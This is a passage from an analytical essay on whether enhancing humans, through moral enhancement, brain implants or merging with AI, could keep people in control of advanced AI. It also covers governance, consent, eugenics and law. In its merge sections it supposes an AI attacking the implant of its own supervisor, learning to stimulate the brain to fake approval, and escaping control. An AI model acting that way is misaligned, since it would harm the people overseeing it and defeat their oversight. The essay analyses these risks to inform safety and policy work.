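Moral enhancement would have to be extremely effective to remove the danger they describe. If it halved people's willingness to cause a catastrophe, the 63% chance would fall only to 39%. Lowering the chance to 1% would require reducing willingness by about 99%.

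### Harris's reply

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) disputes that it is easier to harm people than to help them. He cites a passenger who stopped a bomber in 2009 on a flight carrying 290 people, and vaccines that have saved millions. Persson and Savulescu answer that people can save many lives only when those lives are already in danger, whereas the chance to do harm comes up every day.

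Harris's stronger objection is that a careless person with powerful technology could cause a disaster without meaning any harm, and better motives would not prevent it. This applies particularly well to AI if, as Benson-Tilsen thinks, most leading developers don't want anyone to die but have failed to understand the danger. Kinder developers might take fewer risks with other people's lives, but they could still make the same technical mistake. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence is also a danger, and say they claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary, not enough on its own.

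Harris also argues that delaying cognitive enhancement would lead to avoidable deaths, because faster science could cure diseases or help prevent other disasters. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that the delay could hold back moral enhancement too. Persson and Savulescu deny that they asked for a delay. They want both kinds of enhancement, with some of the faster research going towards moral enhancement. Their answer is reasonable, but if cognitive enhancement comes first, people will still have more power and no better morals for a time.

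Harris thinks cognitive enhancement and education are the best forms of moral enhancement. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, which people can correct by reasoning. He doubts that a drug could remove bad aversions without weakening good ones, such as the horror people feel at torture. He also thinks that being good has no merit unless a person is free to be bad. Persson and Savulescu reply that a thoroughly decent person already finds some acts unthinkable, and nobody regards that person as less free.

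There is little evidence that biological methods could work. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that stimulation is more likely to change some kinds of moral decision than to make people morally better in general. That might ease Harris's worry about freedom, but it offers little hope of the improvement Persson and Savulescu want.

They have also discussed a more drastic idea, the "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and block those that would lead to atrocities. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom. But a machine that could predict and block decisions in this way would be a very powerful AI, and people would have to make it safe before they could rely on it.

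A reader of *New cause area* suggested a milder scheme: a charity would offer free cognitive enhancement to people who also agreed to a moral enhancement. The reader acknowledged that someone would have to decide what counts as moral improvement. The scheme would also suit only adults, because an embryo cannot agree to it. With genetic methods, parents would be choosing their child's morals as well as intelligence.

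## Would merging with AI keep humans in control?

Even strongly enhanced people would have to oversee AI systems that work much faster than they do. Some technologists hope to avoid this problem by merging the brain and AI into one system. No existing device does this. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine profile, Vance calls Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, "the closest thing we have to a cyborg". But Arbaugh's implant only lets him control a computer, and no AI takes part in his thinking.

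The case for merging combines three claims:

- A faster connection would let people direct AI better.
- Recordings of brain activity would teach AI what people value.
- A joined system would contain no separate AI for people to lose control of.

### What the advocates propose

In *The Merge*, a December 2017 blog post with the same title as Vance's article, Altman argued that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become "one team" whose members care about everyone's well-being. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

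Altman used the word "merge" loosely, and it could mean electrodes in the brain or a very close friendship with a chatbot. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones, social media and search engines were steering what people do, feel and think. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. By May 2026 he was describing OpenAI's aim as building tools to augment people, "not entities to replace them", according to The Nation (2026).

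Elon Musk's argument is mainly about speed. At a Neuralink event in July 2019, he said that people would be left behind even if AI were benign, and that a fast enough brain-computer link would let them choose to merge with it (Dawn's *Musk shows off progress on interface linking human brains to computers*). He called his goal a "well-aligned future" (Dezeen's *Elon Musk's Neuralink implant will "merge" humans with AI*). Olson's *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (2026) describes his more recent plan to make more implants so that humans can keep pace with superintelligent AI.

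Musk gave figures for the argument in a September 2026 interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese business-news report, he estimated that people communicate at no more than about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange a trillion. He said that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines, and that without it, an AI dealing with a person would be like a person talking to a tree.

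In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto published on 2 October, Pugnet (2026) contrasts two ways of keeping AI aligned. "Alignment-by-control" constrains the machine from outside, with measures such as permissions and stop buttons. "Alignment-by-integration" couples human values and intentions directly to the machine. He argues that BCIs would help with integration by revealing how the brain works, supplying training data about what people want, and widening the connection between brain and machine.

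Pugnet expects control to work for the next few years but thinks that "only integration will last". He believes people have only a brief period, the "Phase Lock Window", to set the terms before AI becomes too powerful to steer. But if control fails around 2030, implants that improve healthy people's thinking are unlikely to be available to replace it before 2036.

### Would a faster connection give people better control?

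By Musk's own figures, an implant could not close the gap in speed between people, who communicate at 100 bits per second, and computers, which communicate at a trillion. Computers are 10 billion times as fast. If an implant made people communicate a thousand times faster, computers would still be 10 million times as fast.

People do not have to match an AI's speed to direct it. At about 1 bit per character, a 100-character sentence carries about 100 bits, enough in principle to pick one option out of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A short instruction can therefore direct a lot of work if the AI understands it and tries to carry it out. If the AI has other goals, a faster connection will not make it follow the instruction.

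The time people need to make a decision is a bigger obstacle. Suppose an AI agent takes 1 second to complete each step and a person takes 60 seconds to approve it.

| Reviewer | Time per step | Human share of that time | Time for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | 61 seconds | 98% | 16.9 hours |
| Twice as fast | 31 seconds | 97% | 8.6 hours |
| Ten times as fast | 7 seconds | 86% | 1.9 hours |
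| No reviewer | 1 second | 0% | 17 minutes |

Doubling the reviewer's speed nearly halves the total time, but the reviewer still accounts for 97% of the time that remains. An employer who had already paid for the enhancement could make the work another 31 times faster by removing the reviewer. The temptation to do this would grow as AI improved. If the agent needed only 0.1 seconds per step, removing the enhanced reviewer would make the work about 300 times faster.

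The example also relies on the generous assumption that implants speed up the reading and thinking as well as the reply. Approving or rejecting a step takes a single bit, which a person can already send with a mouse click.

Having people approve whole plans instead of individual steps could save far more time. If a reviewer spent 60 seconds approving a plan for 100 steps, those steps would take 160 seconds instead of 6,100, and the reviewer wouldn't need surgery. In practice, the plan might take longer than a minute to check, and the agent could depart from it between approvals. Even so, a company that wants both speed and oversight would do better to identify the decisions that merit a person's time than to wait for enhancement to make people faster.

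A faster connection might be more useful for explaining to an AI what people want. A reviewer could pass on doubts, priorities and exceptions that they would not bother to type. This would help with an AI that is trying to follow instructions but misunderstands them.

However, the connection would probably contain another AI. OpenAI expects BCIs to benefit from AI operating systems that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. A system like this fills gaps in the signal with its own expectations, which is a problem when the person wants something unusual. Suppose a reviewer approves 99 steps out of 100. On the next step, the system picks up a brain signal that is 20 times as likely if the reviewer wants to reject the step as if they want to approve it. The odds that they want to reject it are:

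(1 ÷ 99) × 20 ≈ 0.20, which is a probability of about 17%

The system would treat the reviewer's response as probable approval, and a dangerous step could go ahead against their wishes. Designers could make the system pause for confirmation whenever it detected a possible rejection, but the extra checks would use up some of the time the implant saved. An ordinary stop button avoids the problem because nobody has to guess what pressing it means.

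### How brain recordings could train AI

Companies already train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Thorsten Zander, a professor and co-founder of the neurotechnology company Zander Labs, wants to use brain signals instead, as he explains in Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*. He works on passive BCIs, which read a person's mental state from outside the skull without any effort on their part. Training could work like this:

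1. A person reads an AI's answer while sensors record their brain activity.
2. A decoder estimates whether they are confused, surprised or have noticed a mistake.
3. The training software turns these estimates into a score and adjusts the AI to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Continuous recording might show which sentence in an answer was at fault, whereas a rating usually gives one score for the whole answer. Zander calls his group's work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem". He has a commercial interest in the work, and better feedback would address only part of the alignment problem.

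In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) consider another use of brain data, which is to make an AI's internal representations more like a person's. For example, researchers could record how the brain responds to pictures of a dog, a wolf and a truck. If the responses to the dog and the wolf are similar, training would penalise the AI for representing the dog as more like the truck than the wolf. The hope is that the AI would then learn new things from fewer examples and handle unfamiliar situations better.

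Mineault and colleagues suggest that training on brain data might make an AI safer by helping it do what people mean and respond safely to unexpected inputs. They do not list such training as a way of checking that an AI works as intended, so people would still need to oversee the result. They describe many of the ideas in their review as "in embryonic form". Apparently no one has published a test of whether training on brain data makes an advanced AI's goals safer.

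Even if a test showed that a human and an AI share representations, it would not show whether they share values. A fraudster, for example, can understand a victim's hopes and fears very well without caring about the victim.

### Why approval is not the same as a value

A brain signal of approval records a person's reaction at one moment, which may differ from their considered values. Those are the values they would still endorse after learning the facts, thinking about the consequences and hearing objections. A manager might feel relieved when an AI agent finishes a job early, then object the next day on learning that it skipped the safety tests.

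The signal also cannot contain knowledge the person lacks. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a hidden defect were confident in the finished code. An agent trained on their brain signals would probably have learned that the defective code was good.

More recordings would reduce random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not mistakes that most people share. If people tend to trust fluent writing, their brains will signal approval of fluent nonsense, and training will encourage the AI to produce more of it. Zander himself discusses the risk that social networks could use unconscious brain reactions to manipulate people, and why regulation alone is unlikely to prevent this.

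Pugnet argues that brain data would let AI learn human values directly, instead of inferring them from "cognitive artifacts" such as text. But a decoder must learn from labelled examples. Movements are easy to label because researchers can tell a patient which one to attempt. To label values, they would have to rely on what the person said or did. Brain data could supplement people's words, but researchers would still need the words to interpret it.

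Mineault and colleagues accept that copying the brain more closely would, if done naively, reproduce human weaknesses, including favouritism towards people like oneself and a tendency to fall for manipulation. They suggest copying only selected strengths, such as reliable perception and the capacity to cooperate. Somebody would have to decide which traits to copy, and that choice could not be derived from brain recordings.

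A more modest use of brain signals would be to flag decisions for a second look. If a reviewer approved a step while their brain activity suggested confusion, the system could prompt them to check it again. The reviewer would still make the decision, and a wrong reading would waste only a little time.

### Which part of a joined system decides?

Musk bases his answer on the structure of the brain. In an undated remark collected by organism.earth, he says that the cortex, which does much of the brain's thinking, mostly serves the limbic system, a group of areas involved in emotions and drives. In his best case, AI would become a "tertiary cognition layer" on top of these two. By this reasoning, the most intelligent part of a system need not be in charge, since the cortex serves the less intelligent limbic system.

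Musk's account simplifies the brain, but it gives a reason to doubt that the more intelligent part always takes over. The comparison with AI is weak because the cortex and the limbic system evolved together, and neither can survive without the other. A company would train the AI layer for the company's own purposes. The layer could also keep running after someone cut the connection, so the person might depend on an AI that does not depend on them.

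The limbic system does not fully control the cortex either. People use contraception and artificial sweeteners to satisfy drives while avoiding the results those drives evolved to produce. A very capable AI layer might similarly find ways to make a person feel satisfied without doing what is good for them.

The difference in speed also matters inside a joined system. Suppose the system takes one step a second without waiting for approval, and the person needs 60 seconds to consider a step properly. In an eight-hour day, the system would take 28,800 steps and the person could consider 480 of them, or 1.7%. Doubling the person's speed would raise this to 3.3%. The AI would decide everything else, and might also choose which steps to show the person.

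An advocate could reply that people do not consciously control most of what their own bodies do. Someone who picks up a cup is in control of the action without choosing how each muscle moves. This works because the unconscious parts of the brain generally pursue the goal the person has chosen, and the person notices if the hand misses the cup. Developers would still have to align an AI layer so that it was just as reliable on tasks where the person might not notice a failure.

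Pugnet's title borrows the term "phase lock" from electronics, where, he explains, a circuit anchors itself to a master reference. One side sets the timing and the other follows, so a perfect lock between a person and an AI could leave either one in charge. For the person to stay in control, the AI would have to keep following the person despite being faster and more capable.

Musk also expects that if billions of people merged with AI, the outcome for humanity would be the "sum of human will". But preferences do not always add up to a clear answer. Suppose three people rank three possible futures:

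| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If two of three people prefer future A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, every future loses to another in a majority vote. The AI could try to add up how strongly each person feels, but it would need a way to compare desires in different brains, and people would have to agree on the method.

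### Influence from machine to brain

Altman's account of how the merge began is mostly about machines influencing people. He wrote that he had become extremely addicted to the internet and found it very hard to resist what algorithms steered him to do. The algorithms influenced him through a screen, which he could at least switch off.

Implants that stimulate the brain could influence people more directly. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Miao, 2026) reviews systems that measure nervous system activity and adjust their stimulation in response. Researchers have studied these systems as treatments for epilepsy, depression, chronic pain and movement disorders, and are beginning to explore cognitive enhancement in healthy people.

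Whoever sets the target for such a device has some control over the user's state of mind. A patient with epilepsy and their doctor both want to prevent seizures, but an employer might want someone overseeing an AI to stay calm and focused. Alarm is one reason people stop a machine, so a device that reduced it could weaken oversight even while the overseer felt well.

Combining brain stimulation with AI training on brain data would be especially risky. An AI that is rewarded when a person's brain activity indicates approval could learn to produce that activity by stimulating the brain, without doing anything the person would approve of. Engineers could reduce this risk by keeping the two functions in separate systems.

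There is no direct evidence about how merging with AI would affect people's control over their own decisions. MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes "profound risks to human agency" but explains the technology is too immature for experiments, so the project uses simulation. MIT's *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay on brain interfaces, argues that AI could restore patients' autonomy or deprive people of "sovereignty over the mind".

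If people who had merged with AI said they felt in control, that would not prove they were, because the implant might have changed the judgement they used to answer. Researchers could compare the same person's decisions with the implant on and off, and ask people without implants to assess both. They would have to do this before the person became too dependent on the implant to function without it.

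### Security and dependence on a company

A two-way link could also let attackers reach the brain. Guerin (2026) warns in *Neuro-Cyberattack*, an article about military uses, that connecting a soldier's brain to a machine connects the soldier's mind to cyberspace. An attacker who broke into the part that reads the brain could steal recordings or turn a rejection into an approval, and one who broke into the part that stimulates the brain might cause false sensations. Guerin adds that nobody can promise a soldier would avoid irreversible mental changes, because the brain adapts to what it experiences.

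The AI could attack the implant of the person who is supposed to supervise it. Engineers could reduce this risk by giving the implant a manual off switch and allowing it only to read from the brain. But the AI's output would still have to reach the person through their eyes and ears, so the two would not really be working as one system. A closer merge needs more access to the brain, which makes a successful attack more dangerous.

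Users may also come to need the device. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) lists, among the problems in published studies, the loss of functions that participants may depend on. Tu notes that the studies are small and that long-term monitoring is incomplete. A patient whose speech implant fails loses a way to talk, but a person merged with AI could lose part of their memory or reasoning and would have to decide what to do about it without those abilities.

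The company behind the implant would therefore have unusual power over its customers. It could raise the price, replace the AI model or go out of business, and customers might need another operation to switch to a competitor. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs and plans to work with the start-up on AI models. If that work leads to a product, one company could supply both the AI that needs oversight and the link through which people oversee it.

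The philosopher Susan Schneider writes in *AI and the Future of the Mind* that to companies developing these devices, "your brain is an arena for future profit". She warns that without legal protection the companies could sell people's thoughts to the highest bidder, and that dictatorships could use the devices for mind control. Laws on neural data could restrict such sales, but a user would still depend on the company to keep the device working.

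### Would the person survive?

Schneider also doubts that the person who started a radical merge would still exist at the end of it. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone who adds a chip to improve their working memory, then another to connect to the internet, and then more. If each chip takes on 1% of the brain's work, no single chip seems to end the person's life, but after 100 chips the original brain no longer does anything.

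According to TNW (2019), she thinks AI could supplement the brain's activity, but that replacing healthy tissue might at some point end a person's life. Futurism reports that she warned in a Financial Times article that Musk's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind".

One reply is that a person is a pattern of memories, character and ways of thinking, and survives as long as the pattern continues. People already change gradually throughout their lives. But if a person were only a pattern, a computer could make two copies, which could not both be the original person. A radical merge might also change the pattern so much that little of it continued.

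Schneider notes in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019) that some philosophers believe there is no self to preserve. Someone who agreed might still merge to create a more intelligent successor. She thinks people who promote merging, including Musk, should consider these positions, because they could later discover that the technology had done great harm.

Whether a person survives merging with an AI is a separate question from whether humans stay in control. A person could survive the merge and then let the AI make every decision. A merge could also end the original person and produce a successor that still cared about humans. But Musk and Altman present merging as a way for people to avoid being left behind, and it would not do that for anyone it replaced. The implants now in trials do not raise this problem because they do not take over the work of healthy brain tissue.

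### Is there a better alternative?

Advocates reply that the alternatives to merging are worse. Altman wrote in 2017 that the joint development of people and AI probably could not be stopped. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that limiting AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. It also argues that people will need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep control of the world.

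These are reasons to want merging to work, but they are not evidence that it would. Altman also called for worldwide coordination, which people could pursue without implants. Even if Pugnet is right that control from outside will eventually fail, people will need outside control while researchers develop and test a safer link.

Hudson (2017) replied to Altman's post in *We're not in the merge*, pointing out that Altman assumed machines would want to bring people with them. An AI that gained little from its slow human partner would have no practical reason to keep the connection. Developers would have to make it care about people, or at least reliably obey them. If they could do that, a separate AI could be safe too, so people wouldn't need brain surgery to control it.

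Clark (2025), in *Import AI 427*, describes an optimistic essay about the future. The essay assumes that researchers solve alignment first. Brain-computer interfaces improve later, and people can then choose whether to merge with machines.

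## Who would be enhanced, and who would hold them to account?

If enhancement did help people control AI, someone would have to decide who could have it and what powers enhanced people would hold. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a selected group of researchers, while Benson-Tilsen assumes enhancement would be open to everyone. Either way, most people alive today would remain unenhanced, and they would need a way to stop enhanced people who made serious mistakes or abused their position.

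### A selected group

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan relies on a well-designed institution, as well as on visible altruism and gradual enhancement. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they accept that members' own interests can conflict with a group's purpose, and that such conflicts matter far more when the purpose is to create a superintelligence. They expect these problems to be manageable but do not describe the institution that would manage them.

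Altruism is good evidence of character only if it is hard to fake. Someone who donated a kidney ten years before the programme existed is a safer choice than someone who started volunteering when applications opened. Even good screening would make mistakes. If 5% of applicants would abuse their power, and the selectors rejected 80% of them along with 10% of the honest applicants, about 1.2% of those who passed would still be dangerous. A group of 100 would then have a 69% chance of including at least one dangerous person.

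The institution therefore has to be safe even if a few of its members are dangerous. If two randomly chosen members had to approve each dangerous step, the chance that both were dangerous would be about 1 in 7,500. That figure assumes the dangerous members do not find one another or persuade honest colleagues to help them, and very intelligent people might be good at both.

It is harder to give the enhanced group public legitimacy than to find honest members for it. A group chosen by a company would answer to the company's owners, and a group chosen by one government would not answer to people in other countries, who would also have to live with the superintelligence. An international body could appoint members from many countries, but governments would first have to agree on who would choose them.

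### Enhancement for everyone

Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons for open access in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He sees a strong moral case for sharing an effective method, though he does not think its inventors must always share it immediately. He also argues that keeping it from most people would cause justified conflict, making a restricted programme hard to run. Parents already use the technology behind genetic methods to lower their children's risk of disease, so the public has a strong interest in equal access once the expensive early stages are over.

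Open access avoids giving one small group all the power and is easier to defend to the public. But it gives up any control over who becomes more capable, and legal permission would not make access equal. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) describes how expensive implants could create a "cognitive divide". Rich people would buy an advantage, use it to become richer, and then buy a better implant.

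The price of new technology often falls, as it did for mobile phones. Gordon and Seth point out that this does not always happen, and that the first users might pull so far ahead that cheaper implants never close the gap. With genetic methods, the effects of a delay in access would last for decades. If rich families started using them in 2035 and everyone else in 2050, the oldest enhanced children from rich families would be choosing careers before many of the others could read.

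Gordon and Seth also see a danger in everyone having the same device. Users might adapt their thinking to suit its software, which developers would probably have trained on an unrepresentative group. If this made people think more alike, it would be particularly bad for oversight, because a second reviewer is most useful when they notice things the first didn't. Both problems could occur together, with custom implants for the rich and a standard model for everyone else.

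### If only enhanced people can judge AI

If nobody else could check an enhanced team's claim that an AI was safe, the public would have to trust the team instead of the AI. The team would be easier to control than the AI in some ways, because a court could fine or imprison its members. But Benson-Tilsen worries that society would struggle to punish unusually intelligent people. He adds that the public might trust them too much, and that they might wrongly persuade society to let them build very advanced AI.

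Ordinary institutions could still check a lot. A judge does not have to understand a proof to find out that its author hid a failed test or took money from an AI company. Courts can order people to hand over emails and testify under oath. Legislators can limit a group's budget and computing power, and make its mandate expire unless they renew it. These powers work well against fraud and broken rules but do little against honest mistakes, and punishment comes too late if a mistake lets a dangerous AI escape control.

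Outsiders could test enhanced researchers more directly by recording which hard problems they expect to solve and whether they succeed, though only a long record could show that a team is almost never wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that such researchers might reach the point where "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed". If a team solved the first twenty problems it expected to solve, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row.

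Auditors could also test the team with planted flaws. One enhanced group would hide a flaw in an alignment method and give the auditors a sealed description of it. A second group would look for the flaw, and the auditors would only have to compare its answer with the description. This would measure how well the second group finds flaws that the first can think of, provided the two groups did not collude.

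Independent replication is useful for the same reason. If two teams each approve an unsafe method 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve it only 1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both will still approve it 10% of the time. Benson-Tilsen warns that an early cohort of enhanced people could form a close community whose members think alike and check one another less. Teams in different countries, with different training and a reward for finding errors, would be safer. If they disagreed, governments could keep the AI switched off without knowing which team was right.

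Elected governments should make the most dangerous decisions, with enhanced people advising them. This arrangement would be weak if politicians approved whatever their enhanced advisers recommended, so the law could require separate teams to agree before anyone acted.

Implants would make it harder to assign blame. Gordon and Seth note that a device might misread a command without its user realising. They also note that a device that worked well could make its user responsible for more and leave fewer excuses for mistakes. If an overseer's implant approved an action that the overseer had meant to reject, a court would need reliable records from both the device and the AI to decide who was at fault.

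### Consent under pressure

An adult who understands the risks can agree to a brain implant, but that consent may become less meaningful over time. Gordon and Seth give the example of someone who uses an implant to become less prone to addiction. The change seems harmless if the person wanted it beforehand, but much harder to judge if the implant produced the wish. An overseer who agreed to a series of upgrades could set limits before the first one and name someone who could pause the rest.

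In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which covers devices and procedures that interact with the nervous system. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance. According to a summary published by UNESCO's national commissions, employers should introduce neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them. Each worker should have to opt in and be free to opt out at any time, and employers should not collect neural data outside working hours. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that governments should also prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use enhancement.

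An AI company that hired only overseers with implants would apply this kind of pressure. But if implants made overseers much better, the company would have a safety reason for its policy. A fairer policy would be to test applicants on the work itself and hire anyone who passed, with or without an implant. If nobody could pass without one, though, the test would have the same effect as requiring implants.

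Competition can pressure workers to get implants even if no employer demands it. If ten equally able people apply for one job, each has a 10% chance. One of them might raise that chance to 30% by getting an implant. Once all ten have implants, each is back at 10% and has taken on the risk of brain surgery, though the public may benefit from their better work. Gordon and Seth likewise expect that people may have to use implants to avoid falling behind economically.

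Soldiers are in a weaker position than most employees because they must obey orders and cannot simply resign. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) lists coercion and military use among the risks of neurotechnology. An army could call an implant voluntary and still reserve promotion for soldiers who accepted it. For consent to be meaningful, soldiers would have to be able to refuse without penalty, and to have the device switched off or removed when they left the army.

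### Rivalry between states

A government might enhance its scientists or soldiers mainly because it feared a rival would do so first. *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, a literature review, lists the effect of implants on international relations as one of two ways its findings went beyond earlier research.

Benson-Tilsen warns that a regime willing to force enhancement on people might also force them to do AI research. Sharing the technology could reduce a rival's fear of falling behind, but it would also give coercive regimes access to it. Inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban, since an embryo selection programme needs only a clinic and its results would not show for many years.

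### Children altered for a public purpose

Embryos cannot consent to genetic enhancement, so their parents decide. *The principle of genomic liberty*, a proposal published by the Berkeley Genomics Project, argues that parents should have the right to choose their children's genomes. This right would include an "altruistic liberty" to make well-informed choices aimed at giving a child a life that would benefit other people. Parents who hoped to raise an AI safety researcher could invoke this liberty.

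The proposal would restrain governments as well as permit parents to act. It gives parents a very strong right to leave their child's genome alone, so a government could not order families to produce future overseers. It would also allow a ban on making children so obedient that they could say only what they had been told to say, because the proposal relies on children growing up and telling society whether their parents chose well.

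This form of accountability is slow. If the first cohort said at 20 that the change had harmed them, clinics might already have made the same change in children born over those 20 years. The proposal would also let governments ban clearly very unsafe choices, such as traits far outside the human range. That exception might cover Benson-Tilsen's goal of people 7 SDs above average until smaller changes had proved safe.

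A child born for a public purpose should be as free as any other to ignore it. Parents or a government could pressure the child through schooling, money or guilt without breaking any rule about genomes. A safety programme could at least pay for these children's health care whatever career they choose, and refuse to sign contracts that bind them.

UNESCO's guidance on devices is stricter. It advises against using neurotechnology to improve the performance of children who are healthy and have full cognitive function. It does not cover embryo selection, which involves no device in the nervous system.

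### Eugenics and disability rights

Eugenics was the attempt to improve populations by controlling who had children. In the twentieth century, US states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom officials had labelled mentally deficient. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and later murdered disabled people. Critics of genetic enhancement fear it would revive the idea behind these policies, that some people's births are worth more than others'.

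Disability-rights advocates object that selecting against a trait implies that people who have it should not have been born. They argue that much of the disadvantage of being disabled comes from how society treats disabled people, and that support for them may shrink as their numbers fall. Selection for intelligence raises the same concerns for people with intellectual disabilities, especially if its supporters claim that humanity's survival depends on people with very high IQs.

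Defenders of parental choice reply that the great wrong of eugenics was state coercion. *The principle of genomic liberty* would protect blind parents who wanted a blind child and autistic parents who wanted an autistic one, as well as parents who rejected the technology altogether. Families would make different choices, so no official would decide which kind of person should exist. Some people who accept most of this still object that choosing blindness harms the child.

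The reply addresses the fear of forced sterilisation better than the fear of social pressure. If schools and employers reward the same traits, millions of free choices could shift a population toward those traits. The proposal also has an exception that would let the state restrict the choices of parents with severe cognitive disabilities. It includes a warning that governments may judge such cases badly, a very high standard for using the exception, and a preference for letting caretakers decide. Even with these safeguards, the exception applies to the group that earlier eugenic laws targeted.

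Using enhancement to control AI weakens the defenders' reply further, because it gives the government a preferred outcome. A state that pays for embryo selection because it needs more brilliant researchers cannot claim to be neutral about which children people have, as a state that only permits selection can.

### The law on embryos

The United States, the United Kingdom and China all block the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but in different ways.

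| Country | Pregnancy with an edited embryo | Choosing an embryo for intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress stops the drug regulator from considering trials | Legal under federal law, and companies sell it |
| United Kingdom | A crime, with up to 10 years in prison | Clinics may not test embryos for this purpose |
| China | A crime in serious cases, with up to 7 years in prison | Rules limit fertility treatment to medical purposes |

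The US restriction is a condition that Congress has attached to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) budget every year since 2015. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* describes the version in the House's bill for the 2027 financial year. Section 734 would bar the agency from spending money to receive a trial application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification, and would stop any such application from taking effect. Congress could end the restriction by leaving it out of any year's budget.

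The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended, bans clinics from placing an embryo with altered DNA in a woman, with a narrow exception for preventing mitochondrial disease. It also lists the purposes for which clinics may test embryos, chiefly to avoid serious illness or disability. Testing for intelligence is not one of them, though parents can buy it abroad.

In 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. A Chinese court jailed him for three years, and China then amended its Criminal Law in 2021 to make implanting an edited embryo a specific offence.

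### The law on implants and brain data

No regulator appears to have approved a brain implant for improving a healthy person's thinking. In the United States, the maker of a high-risk device has to show that the device's likely benefits outweigh its risks for the intended users, which is much harder when those users can already speak and type. But once the FDA approves an implant for patients, doctors can generally use it for other purposes, so a few healthy people might get one that way. Gordon and Seth support proposals to hold enhancement implants to the same safety and effectiveness standards as medical ones.

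Laws on brain data are developing faster. By July 2026, Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut and Vermont had passed laws on neural data, and Delaware's bill was awaiting the governor's signature, according to Pluribus News. *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) explains that the first four states' laws mostly extend consumer privacy laws to cover neural data as a sensitive category. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* notes that all four define the term differently.

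Laws written for consumers may not suit AI overseers, whose employers would supply their devices. The main federal medical privacy law covers brain data from health care but not from most consumer devices, and Congress had not passed a law specifically on neural data, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026).

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which the governor signed in May, has the broadest aims. It recognises rights to freedom of thought, to the privacy of mental and neural data, and to protection from "unauthorized neurotechnological alterations in mental functions critical to personality".

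But the act sets no penalties and does not define its key terms. The signed text also gives individuals no right to sue, although Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists the Vermont bill among several that would create one. An advisory council has until 15 January 2027 to recommend further protections and definitions. Until Vermont adds a way to enforce the act, an overseer whose employer misused their brain data would have to rely on other laws.
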